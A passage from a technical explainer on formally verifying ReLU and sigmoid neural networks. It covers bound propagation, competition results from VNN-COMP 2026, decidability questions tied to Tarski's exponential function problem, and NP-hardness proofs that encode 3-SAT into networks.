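    y = h1 + x2 ≤ (x1 + x2 + 1) / 2 ≤ 1.5

The limit has fallen from 2 to 1.5. It reaches 1.5 at the input (1, 1), so that is a natural place to look for a counterexample. The network gives y = 1 there, so this input does not break the property. The extra 0.5 comes from the triangle, which allows h1 to be 0.5 when its true value is 0.

The verifier now splits on h1. If h1 is on, y equals x1, and if h1 is off, y equals x2. Both x1 and x2 are at most 1, so one split completes the proof.

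In a deeper network, the verifier substitutes line after line backwards from the output until only the inputs remain. To find an upper limit on the output, it uses the upper line for each ReLU that enters with a positive weight and the lower line for each that enters with a negative weight. Le and colleagues explain that α-CROWN, a widely used method, tunes the slopes of the lower lines by gradient descent, the technique also used to train networks. These calculations are mostly matrix multiplications, which graphics processors perform quickly and for many cases at once.

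A verifier that uses only bounds is incomplete, meaning it may return "unknown" even if the property holds. Case splits make it complete because, in the worst case, the verifier splits on every unstable ReLU, and each remaining case is a linear program with a definite answer.

### Counterparts in program analysis

Each step of the proof has a counterpart in software verification. The closest counterpart is abstract interpretation, which runs a program on descriptions of sets of values, such as intervals, instead of single values.

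| Step in the network proof | Result in the example | Counterpart for programs |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on chosen inputs | (1, 1) gives y = 1 | Testing |
| Interval bounds | y ≤ 2 | Interval analysis |
| Linear relaxation | y ≤ 1.5 | Abstract interpretation with linear relations between variables |
| Case split on h1 | y = x1 or y = x2, both at most 1 | Analyzing two branches separately |

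The triangle also has an exact counterpart in program analysis. When two branches of a program meet, an analysis that uses linear inequalities merges the possible values from each branch into one convex region that contains both sets. For h1, one branch gives the segment h1 = 0 for z1 between −1 and 0, and the other gives the segment h1 = z1 for z1 between 0 and 1. The smallest convex region containing both segments is the triangle. A case split avoids the loss of precision by postponing this merge.

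Some network verifiers take their methods directly from program analysis. In the competition report *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), PyRAT's developers describe it as based on abstract interpretation. Another verifier, NeuralSAT, has the same architecture as the general SMT solver Z3, but uses bounds on the network where Z3 uses general arithmetic procedures. When a combination of splits leads to a contradiction, NeuralSAT records a rule that excludes that combination from the rest of the search.

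The proof does not use two standard program analysis tools for dealing with loops. One is the loop invariant, a condition that holds before the first iteration and that every iteration preserves. Lourenço and colleagues give the example of a loop that computes a factorial by repeatedly multiplying f by i and then increasing i by 1. Its invariant is that f equals (i − 1)! and i is at most n + 1. A verifier that relies on invariants discards the values of all variables that the loop changes and keeps only the invariant. Barnett and Leino warn that this can lose too much information to prove that a correct program is correct. A programmer or another tool therefore has to find a strong enough invariant.

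Widening plays a similar role in abstract interpretation. Suppose an analysis tracks the counter c through the halving loop for t of any size. It finds the interval [0, 0] before the loop, [0, 1] after at most one round, [0, 2] after at most two, and so on without end. Widening stops this by jumping to [0, ∞), which is correct but gives no upper limit.

The analysis of a feedforward network passes through each layer once, so the bounds for each layer have to hold only for that layer. No condition has to hold from one iteration to the next, so the analysis doesn't need an invariant. It doesn't need widening either, because there is no sequence of growing intervals to cut off. The same is true of any loop-free program.

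### The scale reached in 2026

VNN-COMP has compared network verifiers every year since 2020, with a time limit on each query. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 queries about 467 networks, including some with activation functions other than ReLU. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It answered 3,164 queries, or 94%, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, which developers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

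The aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues checked in 2017 are now among the easier tests. The competition used 186 queries about them, including all those on which Reluplex had timed out. Three verifiers answered all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per query. Better hardware accounts for part of the improvement, since all three used graphics processors.

The largest network for which every query was answered was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, which allow anywhere from one to all 150,528 input values to change. On another set of queries, about much smaller image classifiers, the best verifier answered only 38 of 60. The organizers had chosen these queries to be hard, including 18 that α,β-CROWN had failed to answer in an earlier test with a limit of 1,000 seconds.

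The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. The number of unstable ReLUs matters more, as a set of tests called Relusplitter shows. Its developers rewrite a network to have more unstable ReLUs while computing exactly the same function, and they report that properties of the new network are harder to verify.

The results also give a rough idea of how much case splits contribute. One entry, SuperSimple, searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never splits. On a set of malware classifiers, it proved 120 properties, one fewer than α,β-CROWN. On the aircraft networks, it proved 54, while the leading verifiers proved 139. Over the whole track, it proved 544 properties to the winner's 1,982, although it also ran without a graphics processor.

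Some of the answers are better supported than others. The organizers check a counterexample by running the network on it. This check uses floating-point arithmetic, while many verifiers reason about real numbers, so a counterexample close to the limit can fail the check. The organizers gave full credit if the output missed the required condition by at most 0.0001, but in such cases they did not penalize verifiers that had reported the property as true.

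When a verifier answers that a property holds, the organizers have no comparable way to check it. They can refute the answer if another verifier finds a valid counterexample, or if they built the query with a known answer. α,β-CROWN received one penalty for a wrong answer or a missing counterexample, and NeuralSAT received 94, 86 of them on a single set of tests. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to provide a proof whenever they report that no counterexample exists.

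## Does removing loops always make checking decidable?

A program without loops has finitely many paths, so a checker can test each path for an allowed input that follows it to an error. Checking is decidable if one algorithm can perform this test for every path, and whether such an algorithm exists depends on the arithmetic. One exists for ReLU networks because their arithmetic is linear, but not for programs that multiply unbounded integers, even if each program has only one path. Checking is decidable even for programs with loops if their variables can take only finitely many values.

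### Linear arithmetic on real numbers

Each path of a ReLU network gives a list of linear inequalities. Consider the path through the max(x1, x2) network on which h1 and h2 are on and h3 is off, so that y = x1. An input that follows this path and breaks the property y ≤ 1 has to satisfy:

    0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1,  0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
    x2 < x1     (h1 is on)
    0 < x2      (h2 is on and h3 is off)
    1 < x1      (y is greater than 1)

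Fourier–Motzkin elimination decides whether such an input exists by removing one variable at a time. Here, the inequalities containing x2 give it a lower limit of 0 and upper limits of 1 and x1. A suitable x2 exists exactly when the lower limit is below both upper limits, because there is always a real number between two different ones. We can therefore replace the inequalities containing x2 with 0 < 1 and 0 < x1. Only x1 is left, and it must exceed 1 but also has an upper limit of 1. This would require 1 < 1, which is false, so no input on this path breaks the property. The procedure always ends because each round removes a variable.

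Elimination can produce very long lists, since ten lower limits and ten upper limits give a hundred new inequalities. Linear programming avoids this growth. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) uses it for every activation function made of straight pieces. Some of a path's inequalities are strict, like 1 < x1, and ordinary linear programs don't allow these. A common remedy is to add a variable e of at most 1, replace 1 < x1 with 1 + e ≤ x1, change the other strict inequalities in the same way, and maximize e. The original list has a solution exactly when e can be greater than 0.

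Elimination also works for questions that are not verification queries, such as whether the network can produce every output between 0 and 1. This is true if, for every y in that range, there is an input for which the network outputs y. Eliminating the inputs leaves a condition on y alone, and the algorithm then checks whether any y between 0 and 1 violates it.

Bollig instead uses automata to prove that linear real arithmetic is decidable. An automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads one symbol at a time. Bollig writes each real number as a sign and an endless string of binary digits, so 6.5 becomes +110.1000…. Several numbers form parallel rows with their binary points aligned. For each basic statement, such as z = x + y or x ≤ y, an automaton accepts exactly the rows that make the statement true. The automaton for addition mainly tracks a carry.

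Larger statements need combinations of these automata. For "A or B", the new automaton accepts whatever either old one accepts. For "not A", it accepts the well-formed rows that the old one rejects. For "there is an x such that", the construction deletes the row for x. The result is one automaton for the whole statement, and a search through its states shows whether it accepts anything.

The same method works when statements can require some of their numbers to be integers, so checking loop-free programs that mix integers and real numbers is also decidable, provided their arithmetic is linear. These programs can also round down, since rounding x down gives the integer n with n ≤ x < n + 1. But no such automaton can recognize x · y = z. If one could, the method would decide every statement about adding and multiplying integers, and Bollig notes that this problem is undecidable.

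Decidability also depends on how the weights are given. All these algorithms require weights written out in full as fractions. Suppose we instead allow any weight whose digits a program can print. For any program P, let w be 2^(−n) if P halts after exactly n steps, and 0 if it never halts. Another program can print the digits of w by running P one step at a time. The network y = w · x then has a positive output for some x between 0 and 1 exactly when P halts. Verification is therefore undecidable even for a loop-free network with one weight and no ReLUs, when the program that prints the weight contains a loop.

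### Products of real numbers

A loop-free program may also multiply two variables, which no ReLU network can do exactly. This program is an example:

    assume 0 ≤ x ≤ 1
    y := x · (1 − x)
    assert y ≤ 1/4

The property holds because 1/4 − x · (1 − x) equals (x − 1/2)², and a square is never negative. An algorithm can't rely on finding such a rearrangement, but it doesn't need one. Alfred Tarski proved in 1951 that an algorithm can decide every statement about adding, multiplying and comparing real numbers (recounted in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026). His method also eliminates variables. For example, there is a real x with x² + bx + c = 0 exactly when b² ≥ 4c, a condition that doesn't contain x.

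Tarski's result also covers division and square roots. The assignment q := a / b means that q · b = a, with b ≠ 0, and s := √a means that s · s = a, with s ≥ 0. Checking loop-free programs over the real numbers therefore remains decidable when they use addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots, though the known algorithms are much slower than those for linear arithmetic.

Verifying a network requires this result when the property contains products, even if the network is linear on each path. One common property is robustness, which requires that no input close to a given one changes the network's classification. Wurm shows that the difficulty of checking robustness depends on how we measure closeness. If we use the largest change to any single input value, or the sum of all the changes, the allowed inputs form a region with flat sides. Ordinary straight-line distance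 gives a ball, whose equation contains squares.

Products also appear when a network controls a machine. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses the example of a network that sets the acceleration of a car following another car. The researchers derive a polynomial condition on the network's output that rules out a crash. Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, so the researchers first give such a verifier a linear approximation, then use exact polynomial arithmetic in the regions where counterexamples may lie. This combination can settle every such query about a piecewise linear network.

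### Products of unbounded integers

The situation changes if the variables are integers of any size. Here is another program with one path:

    assume x, y and z are integers
    r := x·x·x + y·y·y + z·z·z − 42
    assert r ≠ 0

A counterexample is easy to find over the real numbers, where y and z can be 0 and x can be the cube root of 42. Nobody knew of one over the integers until 2019, when Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found one with three 17-digit numbers.

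We can write the same kind of program for any polynomial p(x1, …, xn) with integer coefficients. It computes p once and reports an error if the result is 0. Checking this program means deciding whether p = 0 has an integer solution. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a method that would decide this for every polynomial, a question now known as Hilbert's tenth problem. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such algorithm exists, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. Checking loop-free programs is therefore undecidable if they may multiply unbounded integers.

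The proof turns any program P into a polynomial p that has an integer solution exactly when P halts. Roughly speaking, the integers x1 to xn encode a complete record of P's run, and p = 0 holds exactly when that record is correct. A longer run needs larger integers, but the polynomial stays the same, so a single assertion can check a computation of any length. The program that evaluates p has no loop because its input already contains the results of P's loops. The checker has to determine whether such an input exists.

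The problem is still semi-decidable, since a checker can try all combinations of integers in order of size until it finds a counterexample.

This result depends on both products and integers. Linear arithmetic on unbounded integers is decidable, as the automata proof shows, and so is arithmetic with products of real numbers. Although the real numbers include the integers, an algorithm for the real numbers would help with Hilbert's problem only if a statement could require x to be an integer. Addition and multiplication can't express that requirement, because any set of real numbers they can define consists of finitely many points and intervals, while the integers are infinitely many separate points.

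The sine function can single out the integers. If w lies between 3 and 4 and sin(w) = 0, then w is π, and sin(w · x) = 0 exactly when x is an integer. A loop-free program over the real numbers can assume these conditions and then compute p. Checking programs that use both products and sines is therefore undecidable, even without loops.

### Sigmoid and tanh networks

Many networks use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = eˣ / (1 + eˣ), rises from 0 to 1, and tanh has a similar shape but rises from −1 to 1. Networks that use only these functions contain no if-then-else, so each has a single path, but it is unknown whether verifying them is decidable.

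Calculating more digits is enough to answer most queries. Suppose each input is bounded and we want to know whether the output can be greater than c. If the highest possible output is greater than c, a fine enough search finds a counterexample. If it is less than c, a verifier can divide the inputs into small regions and prove a tight enough bound for each. But if it is exactly c, neither method finishes, because no number of digits can distinguish equality from a small enough difference. Wurm points out that this problem can arise even in a single run, where it may be impossible to tell which of two outputs is larger.

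To handle exact equality, an algorithm has to reason about eˣ itself. Tarski asked whether the decidability result for real numbers would still hold if statements could also contain eˣ. This is now called Tarski's exponential function problem. Omri Isac, Yoni Zohar, Clark Barrett and Guy Katz connect it to networks in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*. They prove that verification is decidable for a certain class of networks if and only if the answer to Tarski's question is yes. The conditions are:

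- The networks may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a less common function, NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1).
- The weights are rational, and the network computes with exact real numbers.
- The property may combine linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not".

An algorithm for Tarski's problem would also verify these networks. For example, the equation y = σ(x) is equivalent to (eˣ + 1) · y = eˣ, which contains only sums, products and exponentials. Similar equations express tanh and NLReLU.

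The converse is harder, because a network never multiplies two variables, while statements in Tarski's problem can. Isac and colleagues solve this by using neurons backwards. If a query requires σ(a) = x, then a must be the inverse sigmoid of x, which is ln x − ln(1 − x). The inverse of tanh also consists of logarithms. For any x between 0 and 1, most of them cancel:

    σ⁻¹(x) − 2 · tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x)
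      = [ln x − ln(1 − x)] − [ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x)] + ln(1 + x)
      = ln x

For x ≥ 1, NLReLU(x − 1) equals ln x, so queries can express logarithms. Logarithms turn products into sums, since for positive numbers c = a · b exactly when ln c = ln a + ln b.

A gap remains because a verification query is only about whether suitable values exist, while Tarski's problem also includes statements about all values. Isac and colleagues close it with a theorem by Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie about the function e^(1/(1 + x²)). An algorithm can rewrite every statement about this function as a statement that suitable values exist, and deciding the rewritten statements would be enough to solve Tarski's problem.

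The proof needs NLReLU to produce the logarithms. For networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, Isac and colleagues prove only that verification is decidable if the answer to Tarski's question is yes. If the answer is no, verification could still be decidable for these networks. They also cite earlier work showing that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer. The same is true of checking whether an output can reach a given limit, if the answer may be off by a small chosen tolerance, because the algorithm then doesn't have to recognize exact equality.

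Tarski's problem was still open in November 2026. Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that the answer is yes if Schanuel's conjecture is true for real numbers. The conjecture states that if no linear equation with rational coefficients connects n real numbers, then those numbers and their exponentials include at least n numbers that no polynomial equation with rational coefficients connects. For the single number 1, this means that e is not a solution of any such polynomial equation, which Charles Hermite proved in 1873. In general, the conjecture would rule out unexpected coincidences between exponentials, so that an algorithm could recognize when two expressions are equal. D'Aquino and Eterović still treat the conjecture as unproved in *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (November 2026).

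Berarducci and Gallinaro describe an algorithm for deciding statements about the real numbers with eˣ, but a proof that it always halts is missing. The algorithm generates every proof from a short list of axioms until it finds one for the given statement or its negation. The main axiom is that eˣ is its own derivative. The axioms are true, so the algorithm never gives a wrong answer. If Schanuel's conjecture holds for real numbers, one of the two proofs always exists, so the algorithm always halts.

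### Loops with finitely many states

If each variable has a fixed number of bits, a program has finitely many states. A state consists of the current line and the values of all variables. Even if the program has loops, we can check it by starting from every allowed input and following each run until it ends or returns to an earlier state. Once a state repeats, the run cycles through the same states forever.

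For example, suppose a is an 8-bit variable, which holds values from 0 to 255 and returns to 0 after 255:

    a := 1
    while a ≠ 0
        a := a + 2

The variable `a` takes each odd value up to 255 and returns to 1 after 128 rounds. The checker detects this repetition, which shows that the loop never ends. Halting and whether a run can violate an assertion are therefore both decidable for programs with finitely many states. Turing's proof does not apply to these programs because it allows unlimited memory.

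### Loops that always end

Checking can also remain undecidable when loops are restricted but the data is unbounded. In 1967, Albert Meyer and Dennis Ritchie studied programs whose only loops have the form "repeat x times". The variables hold non-negative integers of any size, and the program can set a variable to 0, add 1 to it or copy it. The value of x when a loop starts fixes the number of rounds, so every such program halts on every input. Meyer and Ritchie nevertheless proved that no algorithm can determine whether two of these programs always give the same result.

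We can see why by using a counted loop to run another program for a limited time. Let P be any program without input, and consider:

    input t
    put P in its starting state
    repeat t times
        if P has not halted, carry out its next step
    if P has halted then return 1 else return 0

This program returns 0 for every t exactly when P never halts. An algorithm that could decide whether it is equivalent to the program "return 0" would therefore solve the halting problem. Checking assertions is also undecidable, because if we replace the last line with an assertion that P has not halted, some t violates that assertion exactly when P halts.

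The loop body can be very simple. Marvin Minsky showed that two counters are enough to do any computation, provided a program can add 1 to them, subtract 1 and test whether they are 0. A step of P then needs only if-then-else statements and linear arithmetic. For any particular t, we can unroll the loop into a loop-free program that is decidable to check. But t can be any integer, so there are infinitely many such programs to check. The counted loops in a feedforward network's C code don't cause this problem because their limits are constants.

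### Trying every input

A real computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so a network has finitely many possible inputs. Verification in finite-precision arithmetic is therefore decidable for every feedforward network, whatever its activation functions, because an algorithm can run the network on each allowed input and check the output. One 32-bit input has at most 2^32 values (about 4.3 billion), which take about 72 minutes to test at a million runs per second. With d inputs, there are up to 2^(32d) combinations. Two inputs give up to 2^64, which would take about 585,000 years at the same speed. For the 150,528 inputs of VGG16, the number of combinations has about 1.45 million digits.

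Finite precision also removes the obstacle in Tarski's problem. A computer calculates eˣ with a short program that returns a number with finitely many bits. The checker can run this program and test equality by comparing bits. The answer applies to the rounded network and can differ from the answer for the exact function.

The cubes program shows how large the difference can be. With unsigned 32-bit integers, which return to 0 after 2^32 − 1, it has a counterexample with y = 1, z = 0 and an x whose cube leaves the remainder 41 when divided by 2^32. Such an x exists because the cubes of different odd numbers below 2^32 leave different odd remainders, so every odd remainder occurs. The program then reports an error although x³ + 1 is not 42 in ordinary integer arithmetic.

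### Decidability by loops and kind of data

The table shows, for each class of programs, whether it is decidable to check if any allowed input violates an assertion. Programs whose loops all run a constant number of times count as loop-free. ReLU networks with exact arithmetic are in the second row, in the column without loops. The problem is undecidable for programs with loops over real numbers because real variables can also serve as Minsky's counters.

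| Data and arithmetic | No loops | Counted loops, with the number of rounds set by the input | Any loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of bits | Decidable | Decidable | Decidable |
| Real numbers, linear | Decidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Unbounded integers, linear | Decidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Real numbers with products | Decidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Real numbers with products and eˣ | Open; decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true | Undecidable | Undecidable |
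| Real numbers with products and sines | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Unbounded integers with products | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |

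## Why is checking still NP-hard once the loops are gone?

Removing loops limits the length of each run, but there can still be exponentially many runs. A loop-free program with n input bits has 2^n possible inputs, and a network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n activation patterns. We can translate any instance of Boolean satisfiability into such a program or network, so checking either one is NP-hard. If the arithmetic is linear, both problems are also in NP, because a single path or activation pattern is a short certificate.

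### A formula as a program and as a network

To prove a problem NP-hard, it is enough to take another problem known to be NP-hard and translate its instances into the new one in polynomial time. The usual choice here is 3-SAT, a form of Boolean satisfiability. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses that must all be true. Each clause joins three literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. For example:

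    (x1 or not x2 or x3) and (not x1 or x2 or x3)

The translation into a loop-free program simply copies the formula:

    x1, x2, x3 := arbitrary bits
    c1 := x1 or (not x2) or x3
    c2 := (not x1) or x2 or x3
    assert not (c1 and c2)

The assertion fails exactly when the formula is true, so a counterexample is a satisfying assignment, such as 0 for all three bits. The program needs only one line per clause, plus two more lines. An algorithm that checked every loop-free program in polynomial time would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

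This program has no if-then-else, so it has only one path. It is hard to check because its variables are bits, and the condition for reaching the error can be any Boolean formula. Linear programming can check each path of a ReLU network in polynomial time, so when the program is translated into a network, the difficulty has to come from the number of paths.

Katz and colleagues represent false by 0 and true by 1, and build the network from small parts that they call gadgets. For "not" and "or", these are the expressions already given for circuits. For the clause (x1 or not x2 or x3), the ReLU in the "or" gadget takes 1 minus the sum of the three literals:

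    ReLU(1 − x1 − (1 − x2) − x3) = ReLU(x2 − x1 − x3)

The clause fails only if x1 = 0, x2 = 1 and x3 = 0, in which case this neuron equals 1. For the other seven assignments, x2 − x1 − x3 is at most 0, so the neuron equals 0. The second clause gives the neuron ReLU(x1 − x2 − x3) in the same way. The formula is true exactly when the clause neurons add up to 0.

### Forcing real inputs to be 0 or 1

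So far, the translation works only if every input is 0 or 1, but a network accepts any real number. If every variable is 1/2, the literals of each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause neuron is 0. This happens even if the formula contains all eight different clauses that three variables allow, so the network would have a counterexample although no assignment satisfies the formula.

The precondition can't exclude such inputs, because any set of linear inequalities that allows both 0 and 1 also allows everything between them. Katz and colleagues therefore add another gadget for each variable, using a very small number ε:

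    ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

Katz and colleagues require the gadget's output to be at most ε, and incorrectly state that for x between 0 and 1 this happens only if x is within ε of 0 or 1. With ε = 0.1, the gadget gives 0.1 at x = 0 and x = 1, and 0 from x = 0.1 to x = 0.9, so every x between 0 and 1 passes the test. Sälzer and Lange point out the error, as do Manino and colleagues, and Katz and colleagues repaired it in a later version of their paper.

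Manino and colleagues replace the condition with the one that encoded a program's jumps earlier:

    x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0

The left side equals x for x ≤ 1/2 and 1 − x for x ≥ 1/2, so it is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. Sälzer and Lange's own repair, ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2, is the negative of this function.

The two translations now correspond part by part:

| Part of the formula | Loop-free program | ReLU network |
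|---|---|---|
| Variable x1 | An arbitrary bit | An input between 0 and 1 with x1 − ReLU(2x1 − 1) = 0 |
| Clause (x1 or not x2 or x3) | c1 := x1 or (not x2) or x3 | ReLU(x2 − x1 − x3), which is 1 if the clause fails |
| All clauses together | c1 and c2 and … | The clause neurons add up to 0 |
| Satisfying assignment | An input that violates the assertion | An input that leads to a forbidden output |

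Manino and colleagues fit the whole network into one hidden layer, with one ReLU per clause and two per variable. They built 96 test networks this way from formulas with 5 to 144 variables, half of them satisfiable. To be sure of the right answers, they constructed each satisfiable formula by choosing an assignment first and adding only clauses that it satisfies. For each unsatisfiable formula, they started from the contradiction "x1 and not x1" and repeatedly replaced some clause c with the two clauses "c or x" and "c or not x".

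The difficulty comes entirely from the tents, the gadgets that force inputs to be 0 or 1. The neuron for the clause x1 ∨ ¬x2 ∨ x3 is 0 exactly when x1 + (1 − x2) + x3 ≥ 1, which is a linear inequality, so without the tents the query would be a linear program. Sälzer and Lange use this to prove that verification is NP-hard even if each ReLU depends on a single value from the layer before. They move the clause inequalities into the output condition, which leaves ReLUs only in the tents.

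### A short certificate for a counterexample

NP-completeness also requires a short certificate for every yes instance. Katz and colleagues propose the counterexample itself. Sälzer and Lange object that a real number can have endlessly many digits, and that Katz and colleagues give no reason why some counterexample should have only a few. Their own proof uses the activation pattern as the certificate:

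1. Guess for each ReLU whether it is on or off.
2. Collect the linear conditions for this pattern, the allowed inputs and the forbidden outputs, as in the previous section.
3. Solve the resulting linear program.

A counterexample exists exactly when some guess leads to a solution. For a network with 300 ReLUs, the guess is 300 bits long, and the remaining steps take polynomial time. The proof also closes the gap in the earlier argument, because a linear program with rational coefficients that has a solution has one whose total number of digits is polynomial in the length of the program. Every network that has a counterexample therefore has a short one, so Katz and colleagues' certificate works.

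The same proof covers loop-free programs with linear arithmetic on real numbers if "if-then-else" replaces "ReLU". The certificate is the list of branch outcomes, and a linear program determines whether any allowed input follows those branches to an error. Every ReLU network can be written as such a program, so checking these programs is also NP-hard, and therefore NP-complete. The same holds for linear arithmetic on integers, because solvable systems of linear inequalities over the integers also have short solutions.

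If a program can multiply two real variables, even a single path gives a system of polynomial inequalities. Solving such systems is NP-hard and needs only polynomial memory, but nobody has proved that the problem is in NP.

### Which restrictions make checking easier?

Limiting the number of layers and outputs does not help. Sälzer and Lange prove that checking is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. For a formula with n variables, their network computes:

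    y = |x1 − 1/2| + … + |xn − 1/2| − (sum of the clause neurons)

Two ReLUs produce each absolute value, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The forbidden output is y = n/2. Each variable contributes at most 1/2, only at 0 or 1, and clause neurons can only lower the total, so y reaches n/2 exactly at the satisfying assignments. For the single clause (x1 or not x2 or x3), the target is 1.5. The input (0, 0, 0) reaches it, (0, 1, 0) gives 0.5 because the clause fails, and (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) gives 0. The problem stays NP-hard even if the weights and constants take only three values (one negative, one positive and zero).

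Verification is easier when few ReLUs are unstable, meaning that their input can be either positive or negative over the inputs being checked. A network with k unstable ReLUs has at most 2^k activation patterns, so a verifier has to solve at most 2^k linear programs. For k = 10 that is 1,024, however many inputs the network has.

Another option is to limit the number of inputs. With two inputs, each ReLU in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line in the plane. If that layer has 300 ReLUs, their lines divide the plane into at most 45,151 regions, each with its own activation pattern, and all other patterns are infeasible. James Ferlez and Yasser Shoukry used this observation in 2020 to prove that checking networks with one hidden layer takes polynomial time if the number of inputs is fixed.

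*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to deeper networks. The algorithm divides the input space into regions for the first layer, then divides each region again for the second layer, and so on. It discards empty regions and solves a linear program in each remaining one. With d inputs, L hidden layers and at most n ReLUs per layer, the running time is n^(L·d) times a polynomial in the length of the query, which is polynomial if d and L are fixed.

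The exponent makes this impractical unless d and L are very small. The aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues checked have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each. Fifty flat boundaries divide five-dimensional space into at most about 2.4 million regions, so six layers allow up to about 2 × 10^38. That is far fewer than the 2^300 combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, but still too many to list.

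A better algorithm might remove d from the exponent of n. Its running time could still grow quickly with d, for example as 2^d · n², but be manageable for small d. With d = 10 and n = 1,000, this is about a billion steps, compared with 10^30 for n^d. Problems with such an algorithm are called fixed-parameter tractable. Froese and colleagues prove that verification is not fixed-parameter tractable, even with one hidden layer, unless a widely believed assumption in complexity theory is false. Under a related assumption about the difficulty of 3-SAT, no algorithm can do much better than listing the regions.

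Their proof starts from a graph whose nodes have k colors. The problem is to find one node of each color such that every two of the chosen nodes are connected. The number of inputs has to stay small, so a network with one input per node would not do. They use one input per color, and its value is the number of the chosen node. The network then adds up two kinds of spikes, each of height 1 and made from three ReLUs:

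- For each color, there is a spike wherever the input equals the number of a node of that color.
- For each pair of colors, there is a spike wherever the sum of the two inputs equals the sum for two connected nodes.

The node numbers come from a sequence such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, in which no two pairs have the same sum. For example, only nodes 2 and 4 add up to 6. With three colors, the output reaches 6 if the graph contains three such nodes, and otherwise stays at 5 or below.

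Froese and colleagues prove that checking is NP-hard even with a single input if the network can have any number of layers. Their proof packs many choices into one number, as the digits of 407 hold the choices 4, 0 and 7. A layer of ReLUs finds the leading digit by counting how many of the thresholds 100, 200, …, 900 the number has reached. The network then subtracts 400 and passes 7 to the next layer, which finds the next digit in the same way. The digits identify the variables to set to true, and the remaining layers evaluate the formula. A loop-free program can unpack its input by the same steps, using comparisons and subtractions.

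Some related questions are easier. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, studied whether a network with one hidden layer ever maps two different inputs to the same output. This problem is also hard in general, but it is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs.

### Networks with finite precision

The proofs so far assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) determines how rounding affects the complexity. It distinguishes two kinds of instance. In one, the network is already quantized, so each weight is stored in the number format the computer will use. In the other, the weights are exact fractions, and the query specifies a format to which all numbers must be rounded.

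They also distinguish two kinds of property. Linear properties consist of linear inequalities, as before. Bit-vector properties apply AND, OR, NOT and equality to individual bits of the inputs and outputs.

| Network in the query | Linear properties | Bit-vector properties |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fractions, no rounding | NP-complete | Not considered |
| Already quantized | NP-complete | NP-complete |
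| Exact fractions plus a fixed-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact fractions plus a floating-point format with constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact fractions plus any floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard and in NEXPTIME |

PSPACE-complete problems are the PSPACE-hard problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. NEXPTIME is like NP, except that its certificates may be exponentially long and may take exponential time to check.

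For quantized networks, NP membership is easy to prove. The certificate is an input, which needs no more bits per number than a weight does, and running the network on it takes polynomial time. The 3-SAT translation still proves NP-hardness because it needs only simple numbers such as 0, 1/2 and 1, which the usual formats store exactly.

When the format is a separate part of the query, the bit width is written in binary. A width of 1,000,000 takes only 20 binary digits to write, but a single input then has a million bits. A counterexample can therefore be exponentially longer than the query, so an algorithm can no longer guess it and run the network in polynomial time.

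Alsmann and colleagues argue that linear properties avoid this problem because solvable linear programs have short solutions, so a short counterexample exists even if the format allows long ones. They assume that rounding the weights takes polynomial time. They also apply a fact about exact linear programs to rounded arithmetic, and explain only briefly why it still holds.

With bit-vector properties, the counterexample may have to be long. Suppose a network outputs both x and 2x. In binary, 2x is x shifted one place to the left, so a property that compares the two outputs bit by bit can relate every bit of x to its neighbor. A long chain of these relations can describe a long computation in which each bit depends on the one before.

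A polynomial amount of memory is still enough for fixed-point numbers. Alsmann and colleagues construct an automaton that reads the bits of the inputs and outputs from right to left, much like Bollig's automata for real numbers. It tracks its position, the carries, the rounding and a guessed activation pattern. The size of the carries depends on the weights but not on the bit width, so each state has a short description. An algorithm can search for an accepting run while storing only the current state.

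This method fails for floating-point numbers of any exponent width. Adding two such numbers requires shifting one to line up their digits, possibly by a very large distance, and the automaton would have to store all the bits in between. Whether verification in this case is NEXPTIME-hard is an open question.

A 2021 paper by Thomas Henzinger, Mathias Lechner and Đorđe Žikelić proves that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard when the properties are bit-vector formulas. People have often concluded from this result that quantization makes verification harder. Alsmann and colleagues correct two misunderstandings about it: the paper does not prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete, and the NP-completeness results it is compared with are about linear properties.

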